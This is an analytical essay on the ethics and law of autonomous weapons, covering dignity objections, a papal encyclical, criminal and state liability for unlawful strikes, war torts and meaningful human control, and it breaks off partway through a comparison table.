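The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than people do. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he asks only that they behave better than the average soldier, not that they be morally perfect. He relies mainly on a US Army survey of troops in the Iraq War, published in 2006. Soldiers admitted to war crimes, described others they had seen but not reported, and often did not know what a war crime was. A machine would not be afraid or want revenge for a dead friend.

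The survey is evidence about soldiers, so it cannot show that a machine would do better. A robot that never panics may still mistake a crutch for a rifle. But one reason to expect an improvement does not depend on machines seeing better than people. According to Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots*, advocates of autonomous weapons point out that a robot does not need to protect itself and so can take more risks before firing. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or has bad brakes. A robot could let the car come close enough to find out, and if it guessed wrong, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier.

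That advantage depends on orders. A commander with few robots might program them to protect themselves, and then the driver would be no safer. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence research centre, adds that following rules consistently is not the same as acting morally. A system trained in cities may treat ordinary behaviour in the countryside as hostile, and it will make the same mistake every time. This is a reason to test carefully and to doubt any general claim that machines are more humane than soldiers. It does not show that a machine that did harm fewer innocent people would be worse than a soldier.

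### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, were concerned with the person who dies. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone who takes a life must recognise its value, even when the killing is lawful.
2. A machine cannot recognise the value of a life. It can only compare sensor readings with a stored description.
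3. So people who let a machine choose whom to kill violate the dignity of those it kills.

The obvious reply is that killing people with bombs and mines doesn't respect them either. An artillery crew may shell a map reference without seeing anyone, and a mine can be set off by a person or an animal. One could answer that the gunners at least decided to attack that place, knowing that people might be there. But so did the commander who released munitions over an area.

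Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow holds that killing justly in war requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes this person a legitimate target. He thinks a robot's choice breaks that relationship, because no person has decided to kill this particular target. Skerker and colleagues point out a difficulty that Sparrow acknowledges. It is doubtful that a robot could come between the commander and the target in this way unless it were a full moral agent, in which case it could recognise the target as a person.

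Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons with weapons that are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues reply that poison gas and napalm belong in that category because they cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. A critic of autonomous weapons could consistently accept that mines and long-range shelling violate dignity too, but that objection applies to most of modern warfare and gives no reason to single out autonomous weapons, which aim more accurately.

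Skerker and colleagues suggest a different explanation: soldiers on opposing sides have in effect made a contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. Sending a machine breaks the contract. This distinguishes autonomous weapons from bombs, which a person aims. However, the argument covers only soldiers, because civilians have not given up any rights, and it sets aside the harder case of conscripts. It also makes the wrong depend on what soldiers have agreed to. Patients consent to treatment by machines that do not understand the value of a life, so if both armies preferred to face machines, perhaps because the machines accepted surrenders more reliably, it is not clear why they could not change the terms.

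A human attacker can also show mercy, which a machine may not. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. He did not fire, because the man was so obviously a fellow creature. The laws of war would have allowed him to shoot, and a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have done so. Filler writes that machines "do not seek revenge, but neither can they recognize mercy." *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* describes such weapons as carrying out their programmers' decisions, but still objects that they replace human agency with artificial agency. The objection is most persuasive if the weapon replaces a person who might have refused to fire. Losing that person is a real loss, but partly because the people they would have spared are killed, and those deaths belong in any comparison of how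 many people each method would kill.

### A machine that kills half as many civilians

Suppose an army has to drive enemy forces out of a district where 10,000 civilians live. Human crews would kill 20 civilians by mistake. Autonomous weapons would kill 10, while doing the job equally well and causing the same number of enemy deaths. If every civilian faces the same risk, each has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed with human crews and a 1 in 1,000 chance with autonomous weapons.

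The dignity argument hardly applies to these deaths. A pilot who mistakes a family's van for an army truck and bombs it does not recognise the family as people either, because he does not know they are there. If recognition matters, it matters mostly for the soldiers the attacker means to kill.

The civilians would also have good reason to choose the machines. An advocate of dignity can reply that people are sometimes not permitted to waive their dignity, and that saving lives does not justify everything. Torturing a prisoner would be wrong even if it saved ten people. But the torturer uses one person to benefit others, whereas this army would lower the risk for the people whose dignity is in question. It would be strange to refuse the machines out of respect for these civilians when doing so would double their chance of being killed.

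The answer could change if the machines spread the risk differently. Suppose 1,000 of the residents are farmers, and the software tends to mistake their long tools for weapons.

| | Human crews | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 20 | 10 |
| Farmers killed | 2 | 5 |
| Risk to each farmer | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Risk to everyone else | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,800 |

The farmers could now complain that the army had made the district safer at their expense. Simpson and Müller would take their side, because they reject policies that save more lives by sacrificing a minority. This objection is more serious than the objection that a machine did the killing, and it would be just as serious if badly trained human crews had made the same mistake.

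If the risk falls evenly, the argument for using the machines is very strong. An army that refused to use them would have to tell ten more families that it had preferred to have humans do the killing. Filler, who is no enthusiast for automation, says that commanders accept avoidable deaths when they choose a less discriminating human process to feel morally safe. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) concludes more modestly that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons and not to ban them yet. Burri also favours further development.

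An army can't assume the figure of 10 deaths, though. Somebody has to build and test the machines to find out whether they spare civilians, and once they exist, an army may use them in places where nobody has tested them. A duty to use whatever spares the most civilians would therefore also forbid using machines based on the manufacturer's claims alone.

### The burden of killing

The American political theorist Michael Walzer popularized the problem of "dirty hands", in which a leader must do something terrible to prevent something worse. Walzer thought that such a leader may be right to act and still ought to feel guilty. Filler applies this to war. He argues that killing may be justified but always leaves a "moral remainder", and that the guilt and hesitation of those who kill help to restrain violence. He fears that AI will serve as a "moral car wash", allowing commanders to feel that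 a system certified the strike and they merely processed it. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, objects that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody at that moment "holds that death in conscience and chooses it".

It seems right that somebody ought to feel the weight of a killing, whatever effect this has. A commander who killed a family in an ambulance and felt nothing would have failed to understand what had happened. But she can feel that weight without having picked the target. She can read the inquiry's report, learn the names of the dead and meet their relatives. Filler himself does not want to ban military AI. He thinks commanders can exercise judgement when they set a weapon's limits and authorise its use, provided they accept the deaths as their own.

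The other claim is that killing becomes easier, and therefore more common, when nobody feels the burden. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Filler reports that drone operators who watch targets for long periods in high definition often end up feeling close to them and morally injured, contrary to the common view that drones turn killing into a video game. An autonomous munition has no such operator, so it would remove even this restraint. But the people who decide to start wars rarely do the killing. The soldiers of the First World War carried a dreadful burden, and the war still lasted more than four years. It also seems unfair to keep traumatising young soldiers in the hope of making politicians more careful.

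Politicians may care more about how many of their own soldiers die. Owuamanam points out that autonomous weapons would spare only the soldiers of the side that owns them, and that the people most likely to face these weapons are those who cannot build their own. He compares them to the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that Europeans used to massacre Africans armed with spears.

The objection that autonomous weapons could make wars more common is a more serious threat to the case for them than either the right-reasons objection or the appeal to dignity, because it can be true even if the machines work perfectly. If they halve the civilian deaths in each war but make wars more than twice as common, more civilians will die. Nobody can calculate in advance how much more common wars would become. But a commander choosing weapons for a war already under way and a government deciding whether to build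 up a robot army could reasonably reach opposite answers.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, takes up several of these arguments. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), signed on 15 May 2026, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo's predecessor, Francis, had taken a similar position in 2024, when he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

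The central passage is paragraph 198, which the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo writes that moral judgement is more than calculation, because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His conclusion also depends on the premises that lethal decisions require moral judgement and that artificial systems are incapable of it.

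| Step | Does it depend on religion? |
|---|---|
| A decision to kill calls for moral judgement. | No. Most secular writers on just war would agree. |
| Moral judgement requires conscience, responsibility and recognition of the other person. | No. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend a similar view without theology. |
| No artificial system can have these. | Not for present machines. To rule out every future machine, one might appeal to a God-given soul, but a secular argument would need a theory of consciousness. |
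| So nobody may entrust a lethal decision to one, however many lives it would save. | Not necessarily. A believer may hold that human life belongs to God, while a follower of Kant could defend an absolute rule on other grounds. |

The bishops add religious support by citing a psalm in which God gives the earth to human beings and by describing human dignity as God's work. For Catholics, the authority of the Pope's teaching is another reason to accept the conclusion. But the reasoning in paragraph 198 does not mention God, and someone with no religion could accept all of it.

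The last step is the weak point, even for believers. The commander who releases munitions against rocket launchers has used her conscience to consider who might die, and has accepted responsibility for it. If the munition then picks out each launcher, she may have entrusted a lethal decision to a machine, or she may have made the decision herself and left the machine only to carry it out. The USCCB lists three demands from paragraph 200: a clear chain of responsibility leading to a person, "self-aware, responsible human control" over lethal force, and shared international limits on the arms race. She could meet the first but fail the second, depending on how much control is enough. Owuamanam, who builds on the encyclical, asks for a narrower ban that covers only weapons designed to target people and weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control. He would strictly regulate the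 rest.

Leo also warns that technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face "lowers the moral threshold of conflict". Owuamanam and Filler make the same prediction, which needs evidence regardless of one's beliefs about God.

Death is irreversible whether a person or a machine decides on it, so irreversibility adds less to the case against letting machines decide than it seems to. Waiting for permission to shoot down a missile can also lead to an irreversible death, that of a sailor on the ship it hits. Irreversibility is still a good reason to have someone check a decision while it can be changed. That reason becomes much stronger as the possible harm grows, and it is strongest for nuclear weapons.

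## Who answers in law when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

The families of the people in the ambulance could ask a prosecutor to charge the commander, seek compensation from the state that sent her, or sue the company that made the munition. To convict, a criminal court has to find that the defendant had a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), but a state may owe reparation even if none of its officials deserves punishment. Lawyers have to reason largely by analogy. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reported that no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

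### Was the attack unlawful?

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and on ambulances doing medical work, and it requires attackers to take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to aim to minimise harm to civilians when choosing their weapons.

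The commander may have broken these rules before any munition reached the ambulance. If she never read the test results, or could easily have used human crews who made fewer mistakes, she probably failed to take feasible precautions. If she read the results, checked whether ambulances were using the roads and chose the safest weapon available, she probably did what the treaty requires. Lawyers disagree about whether the strike would still be unlawful. Some argue that an army breaks the law whenever it attacks a civilian vehicle, however reasonable its mistake. Others argue that the ban covers only vehicles that the attacker knew, or should have known, to be civilian.

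An unlawful attack is not always a war crime. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had committed a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

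The same reasoning protects a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle that he mistakes for an enemy tank, an example Bo takes from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. A mistake of fact is a defence at the International Criminal Court (ICC) if it means the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The commander can therefore escape conviction without a special rule for machines.

### Intent and an 18% risk

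The ICC tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 8 lists "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects" as a war crime (International Criminal Court, 2021). A similar clause protects medical vehicles that display an emblem such as the red cross. Article 8 also makes it a crime to launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause harm to civilians that is "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

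If the commander had released the munitions in order to destroy ambulances, she would be guilty, even though a machine carried out the attacks. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime themselves or "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put it in his father's tea. Grace is guilty of murder, although her son is innocent. Ohlin's *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) applies similar reasoning to weapons and concludes that a commander can be liable for what a machine does whether or not the machine is a moral agent. A munition is not a "person", but a court would hardly need the "through another person" clause to convict someone who used a munition as a murderer uses a gun.

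The commander in the ambulance case meant to destroy military vehicles, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what she knew. Article 30, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges interpreted this as virtual certainty in upholding the conviction of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. An 18% risk is far below that threshold. Knowledge of a circumstance means "awareness that a circumstance exists", and she was not aware that the vehicle was an ambulance.

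Over 1,000 attacks with the same error rate, the probability of at least one wrong attack would rise to about 99.3%, so the commander could be virtually certain that the munitions would hit some vehicle by mistake. But the crime is to direct an attack at a civilian object, and for each attack she could be 99.5% confident that the target was military. If it were enough to be certain that at least one attack would be wrong, almost any general who ordered a long artillery campaign would be a war criminal. Her position would be much worse if she knew that the software mistook nearly every ambulance for a troop carrier and that ambulances were driving through the area. She could then be virtually certain that the munitions would attack ambulances, and she would find it hard to call this a mistake.

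Prosecutors might also struggle to show that she "directed" the attack. In the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, ICC judges took directing an attack to mean "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". The commander had chosen only a type of target, and the munition then selected the ambulance. According to Bo, the international lawyer Paola Gaeta thinks it is unclear whether a prohibited attack caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act. It would be odd if the answer were always no, because a commander could then escape guilt by having a machine choose among civilians she wanted dead.

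### Proving what a commander intended

Commanders seldom state an intent to kill civilians, so courts infer it from what they did. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, argues that this practice makes the responsibility gap smaller than it looks. The ICC judges who tried Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, said that intent to attack civilians may be inferred from factors such as "the means and methods used during the attack" and the number and status of the victims.

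Jain gives the example of a shell that hit the Markale market in Sarajevo on 5 February 1994. Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard experts on where the shell had come from and concluded that Bosnian Serb forces had aimed it at the market. Because there were no military targets nearby, the judges found that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly.

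A court could reason in the same way about a commander who released forty munitions over a hospital district where she knew there were no enemy vehicles, and she could hardly blame the software. But the law still requires a guilty mind, and inference is only a way of proving it. If a commander releases munitions with a low error rate against real military vehicles and one goes astray, there is an obvious innocent explanation. Jain also concedes that the courts have usually had much more specific evidence of intent than their broad statements suggest they need.

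### Courts that accept recklessness

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Continental European law has a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which applies to someone who foresees that harm may result and accepts it. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. According to the Case Matrix Network, which gives guidance on prosecuting international crimes, Article 30 of the Rome Statute includes neither recklessness nor gross negligence.

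ICC judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*. Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (2009) describes how judges at an early stage of the Lubanga case read it into the article in 2007, while judges in the Katanga case chose not to rely on it in 2008. Ohlin still considered the matter unsettled in 2016, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats the exclusion of recklessness as settled by the Katanga case. The article's wording supports this narrower reading, because an event that "will occur" is different from one that might.

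Under a recklessness standard, a court would ask whether the commander recognised a substantial risk and had a good enough reason to take it. Danaher, summarising work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, describes two disputes about this test. The first is whether the commander herself must have thought the risk substantial, or only have known of a risk that the court considers substantial. This matters because officers used to war may accept risks that would horrify a civilian judge. The second is how precisely she must have foreseen the harm, which parallels the philosophers' dispute about whether she had to foresee an ambulance or only a civilian vehicle.

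The table shows how a court might decide different versions of the ambulance case.

| What the commander did | If the court requires intent and knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Released the munitions to destroy ambulances | Guilty | Guilty |
| Ran the 18% risk to destroy parked supply trucks that could have waited | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Ran the 18% risk to stop rocket launchers about to fire on a town | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
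| Relied on test results that the manufacturer had falsified | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she suspected it |

The standard makes the most difference in the second row, which is also the version in which it seemed fair to blame her morally. The ICC's rule therefore probably lets some blameworthy commanders go free.

A recklessness standard might still fail to cover many people who use decision-support software. The Asser Institute, where Bo works, summarises her 2021 research as finding that *dolus eventualis* would often not be met when people and machines select targets together, because working with the machine affects what people understand about the risk. An officer who has come to trust the software may never notice the risk, and so cannot consciously accept it, but a general who has read the error rate could not use that defence.

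An operator may also do wrong by failing to act. Suppose an officer watching a munition's camera feed sees a red cross on the vehicle below and knowingly lets the attack proceed, although she has ten seconds to cancel it. Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) notes that criminal liability for omissions seems to be limited to crimes that require a result. The Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack punish the attack itself, whether or not anyone dies, while the equivalent crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. The officer might therefore be easier to convict in a national court that applies the Protocol and treats omissions like acts. Bo expects such cases to become more important because people increasingly supervise attacks that they do not carry out themselves.

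### Commanders and their subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by "forces" under their effective control. Commanders are guilty if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" test is roughly a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent.

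Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why courts cannot treat a munition as a subordinate and convict the commander for failing to control it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. Nobody can punish a munition either, and a commander may have no time to stop it.

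Command responsibility works better if the subordinate is the person operating the weapon. Suppose a lieutenant deliberately uses the munitions to attack ambulances, and his captain ignores three reports about it. The lieutenant has committed a war crime, and the captain can be guilty of failing to stop him even if she never wanted any ambulance destroyed. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute lowers the standard for state of mind only for the commander. If the lieutenant was merely careless, he has committed no crime under the Statute, so the captain is not liable under Article 28.

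The central issue in Jean-Pierre Bemba's appeal was what counts as a reasonable measure. Bemba is a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 of failing to prevent or punish these crimes, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander has to take only the measures that are feasible and proportionate in the circumstances, not every conceivable one, and that judges should not rely on hindsight. They thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for Bemba to investigate troops in another country.

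The captain could cite this judgment if she had opened an inquiry that failed because witnesses had fled, but it would help her much less if she could have taken the munitions away from the lieutenant with a single order. Automation may therefore make some measures easier to take and leave commanders with fewer excuses for not taking them.

Human Rights Watch asks whether a commander who knows that one robot has acted unlawfully is on notice about others of the same model. If they run the same software, she has more reason to worry about them than about the comrades of a soldier who committed a crime. If one robot destroyed an ambulance, it would be harder for her to claim that a second such strike was an unforeseeable accident, although the robot still would not be a criminal subordinate.

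### The state

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even without proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The UN's International Law Commission set out similar general rules in 2001. A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and make full reparation, for example by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising.

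When a state's soldiers release an autonomous munition, the release is an act of the state, just as firing a shell is, even though the munition itself is neither a person nor a state organ. Even Human Rights Watch, which sees gaps in accountability nearly everywhere else, thinks state responsibility could be assigned relatively easily. Jain recommends relying on it in cases that criminal courts cannot deal with, and argues that the lack of criminal responsibility in these cases may only mean that criminal law is the wrong tool.

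A state is liable only if it has breached the law. It may owe the victims' families nothing if the commander took every feasible precaution and the law excuses reasonable mistakes. If she failed to take those precautions, the state may owe them compensation even though no court could convict her.

Making the state pay is harder. The families usually depend on their own government to bring an international claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Families can seldom sue the foreign state in their own courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. The state that released the munitions also holds most of the evidence, including test results and recordings of the attack.

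A claim can succeed without a court ruling. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated air-defence system called Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had decided whether the attack was lawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 for each death, without admitting legal liability.

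### Suing the military and the manufacturer

Some of the Iranian families had also sued in American courts. According to Human Rights Watch, they lost against both the US government and the manufacturer of the air-defence system because the claims arose from combat.

The US government is immune from civil claims unless it consents to them. It has consented to many claims about careless officials, but Human Rights Watch identifies three exceptions that would probably defeat claims by the families of the people in the ambulance. The exceptions cover combat activities, harm suffered in a foreign country, and policy choices, which might include the decision to buy the munitions. Immunity is narrower in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court allowed families of British soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the Ministry of Defence, though it kept protection for high-level policy and decisions during combat.

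American law also protects companies that supply the armed forces. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot sued a helicopter manufacturer after his son drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

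1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Suppose a US company made the munitions and the Pentagon approved an error rate of 1 in 200. If the munitions met that specification and the company hid nothing, it would have a strong defence. If it concealed a true rate of 1 in 20, it would fail the second and third conditions. Even then, the victims' families might lose, because Human Rights Watch found that American courts had separately protected contractors from claims arising from combat.

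The *Boyle* defence may not cover some AI software. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not apply to a standard design that the military buys off the shelf. A munition built to the Pentagon's requirements is not off the shelf, but a general-purpose language model that a company also sells to banks may be. The more an army relies on commercial models, the harder it may be for their developers to argue that the government chose the design.

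Even if no immunity applied, the families would have to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it fails to match its own design, like a car that leaves the factory with faulty brakes. The munition that hit the ambulance may have matched its design, since the design allowed for 1 mistake in 200. Proving a design defect usually requires evidence that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. That takes expensive experts, and the government may withhold the relevant information as secret.

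European law has become more favourable to claimants. Under an EU directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive would not remove military secrecy or help a family whose claim belongs in an American court.

### Is existing law adequate?

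Human Rights Watch, which wrote *Mind the Gap* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concluded in 2015 that these obstacles were serious enough to justify a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argues that a court can punish a soldier who murders prisoners even if the commander knew nothing, but that there may be nobody to punish if a machine does the same.

Heller replies that a gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. This reply is strong for the ambulance case, because a pilot might also mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, and a court would not convict the pilot of a war crime either. Human Rights Watch is in effect comparing a machine's error with a soldier's crime. Its argument is stronger for Sparrow's imagined aircraft, because a human pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers could go to prison.

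Bo objects that the existing gap is itself unsatisfactory. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved in an airstrike can feel blameless. The officer who estimates civilian casualties feels pushed by the commander towards an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the strike was within acceptable limits and the intelligence was good. Bo also doubts that anyone can measure whether the gap has grown, since armies publish so little about their human errors.

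The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* suggests that a missing guilty mind is less of a concern while a human operator still chooses to use the weapon, though blaming the operator may be unfair if the machine behaves unpredictably.

Existing law works well enough against people who use a machine to murder but badly against those who use one recklessly, and autonomous weapons make that weakness more important. A pilot who attacks a vehicle decides to attack that vehicle, so a court can ask what he thought it was. A commander who releases forty autonomous munitions mostly decides how much risk to impose on whoever is in the area. As an army delegates more of its choice of targets, more of its human decisions will be about risk, and a law based on intent will cover fewer of them.

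This is a reason to change the law on recklessness, but not by itself a reason to ban the weapons. Human Rights Watch has also moved away from asking only for a complete ban. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) still warned of an "erosion of accountability", but called for negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The negotiations would build on the text that government experts agreed that year.

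### New crimes and war torts

The most direct remedy would be a new international crime of recklessly killing civilians. Ohlin points out that international law has no equivalent of manslaughter, the lesser crime that many national systems use for killings without intent to kill. Judges therefore must choose between acquitting a reckless commander and convicting her of the same crime as someone who set out to massacre civilians. A separate crime with a lower sentence would avoid this and cover the commander who ran an 18% risk to destroy a few parked trucks.

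A crime of negligence would also reach a commander who never noticed a risk that she should have noticed. It could punish an officer who released the munitions without reading the test results, but judges would have to decide what a reasonable officer understands about machine learning. Danaher notes that if the standard for liability is too easy to meet, commanders may avoid weapons that would have spared civilians. For ordinary AI agents, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes making users criminally liable for recklessness and, where the risks are common knowledge, without any proof of fault. Such strict liability would be a poor model for war crimes because it could send a commander to prison for a strike on an ambulance that she had done everything reasonable to protect.

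States could add a recklessness crime to the Rome Statute, but it would bind only those that accepted it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties. States could also punish reckless commanders under their own military or criminal law without waiting for an international agreement. American law already covered negligence at the time of the Kunduz strike, so the lack of such a law was not the difficulty in that case.

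Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposes that states pay for what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. According to Ohlin, her original proposal was meant to fill the gap left by criminal courts, which are often unwilling to convict people for mere negligence. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so that a state would have to compensate civilians whether or not anyone had done wrong.

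Human Rights Watch considered a similar no-fault scheme, modelled on the funds that compensate people injured by vaccines. It doubted that governments would accept one, and objected that compensation is not accountability because it condemns nobody. This is true, but if everyone acted reasonably there is nobody to condemn, and the victims' families may still need the money.

Crootof's broader version also gives armies better incentives. Suppose a state had to pay $250,000 for each civilian death. In the district where human crews would kill 20 civilians and autonomous weapons 10, it would pay $5 million for using crews and $2.5 million for using the weapons. If only deaths caused by autonomous weapons were covered, it would still pay $2.5 million for using them but nothing for using crews, so it would save money by choosing the method that killed twice as many people.

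The scheme would need an independent body to decide claims, because a state that investigates its own attacks can deny that they happened or decide for itself how much to pay. After the Kunduz attack, the United States offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, a small fraction of what it had paid for each Iranian killed on Flight 655.

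## What kind of human control keeps a person responsible, and what have states agreed?

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing how much control people should have over a weapon before it kills anyone. The usual term is "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It means enough control for a person to understand, direct and answer for what a weapon does. The term is popular partly because it doesn't specify whether an officer must approve each strike or only set limits before the launch.

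### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to make the phrase precise is a 2018 article by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They built on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action, in the sense that moral responsibility requires, if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people, machines and procedures. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

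1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in the place where it operates.
2. Tracing: at least one of those people understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and realises that others may fairly hold him or her responsible for them.

One can test for tracking by imagining that the facts were different. The commander in the ambulance case has a reason to attack troop carriers and a reason to spare ambulances. Even with nobody watching at the time, her munitions track those reasons if they attack a troop carrier but would not have attacked an ambulance in its place.

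A landmine can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition. The soldier who buries it to stop an invading army may know exactly how it works and what it may do. But her reason for laying it disappears when the war ends, and the mine will still explode under a farmer ten years later. Targeting software can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. It might have spared every civilian so far, although nobody, including its engineers, can say why or when it might stop.

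The tracking condition is too strict for deciding who is to blame. Suppose a militia leader programs munitions to target ambulances, and they do so reliably. The munitions fail the condition because they don't respond to the decisive moral reason against attacking ambulances, yet the leader is clearly responsible because they did what he wanted. For blame, it is enough that a weapon responds to the reasons its user actually has. The requirement that it respond to good reasons is better understood as a standard for which weapons an army should use.

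The tracing condition may be too weak, because one person is enough to meet it. That person might be an engineer who understands the munition but has no say over where the army sends it, while the commander who releases it has never seen the test results. The condition would protect people better if it also required someone who understands the weapon to have the power to refuse to use it.

### Approval, limits and vetoes

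Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers in a district where civilians live, and considers three arrangements. In the first, software proposes targets to an officer, who has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one. In the second, planners restrict autonomous munitions to a certain area, period and type of target, then let them attack without further approval. In the third, the munitions choose their own targets and show each one to a supervisor, who has five seconds to cancel the strike.

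An officer who approves every target is in the loop, but the arrangement can still fail both conditions. His screen might show a map reference, a photograph taken that morning and a score of 92%, but a family has since moved into the building. He would reject the target if he knew about the family, but neither he nor the software can detect them. The system therefore fails to track his reasons, because the strike goes ahead just as it would if the building were empty.

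He also doesn't know what 92% means. It might be the proportion of past proposals that were correct, or only a measure of how closely the building resembles others in the training data. The engineers know what the score measures but don't know that officers rely on it to decide in 20 seconds. If nobody understands the system as the army uses it, the arrangement fails the tracing condition too. Automation bias makes these failures more likely, but they could happen even to a sceptical officer. Giving him 20 minutes would not help unless he could use the time to get a new photograph or ask someone who knew the area.

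Limits can work better, even though nobody sees the target before the strike. Suppose one ambulance an hour picks up a patient somewhere in the district, which covers 100 square kilometres, and every place is equally likely. Suppose also that the munitions detect every ambulance that makes a pickup in their area, and mistake one in ten for a launcher. If they roam the whole district for six hours, the expected number of attacks on ambulances is

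6 × 0.1 = 0.6.

If the planners confine them to 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it is

0.5 × (10 ÷ 100) × 0.1 = 0.005,

or one for every 200 such missions. The limits have made the risk 120 times smaller without any improvement in the software. But the calculation depends on what the planners know. If a field hospital moves into those 10 square kilometres after the launch, the limits will not adjust, so somebody needs to be able to recall the munitions.

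The supervisor with a veto might need two seconds to notice an alert and eight more to recognise a red cross on a grainy picture. With only five seconds to veto a strike, she could not save the first ambulance, but she could ground the remaining munitions afterwards. She therefore has some control over the operation but almost none over a single strike.

| Arrangement | Would an unexpected ambulance stop the attack? | Who could understand the risk? |
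|---|---|---|
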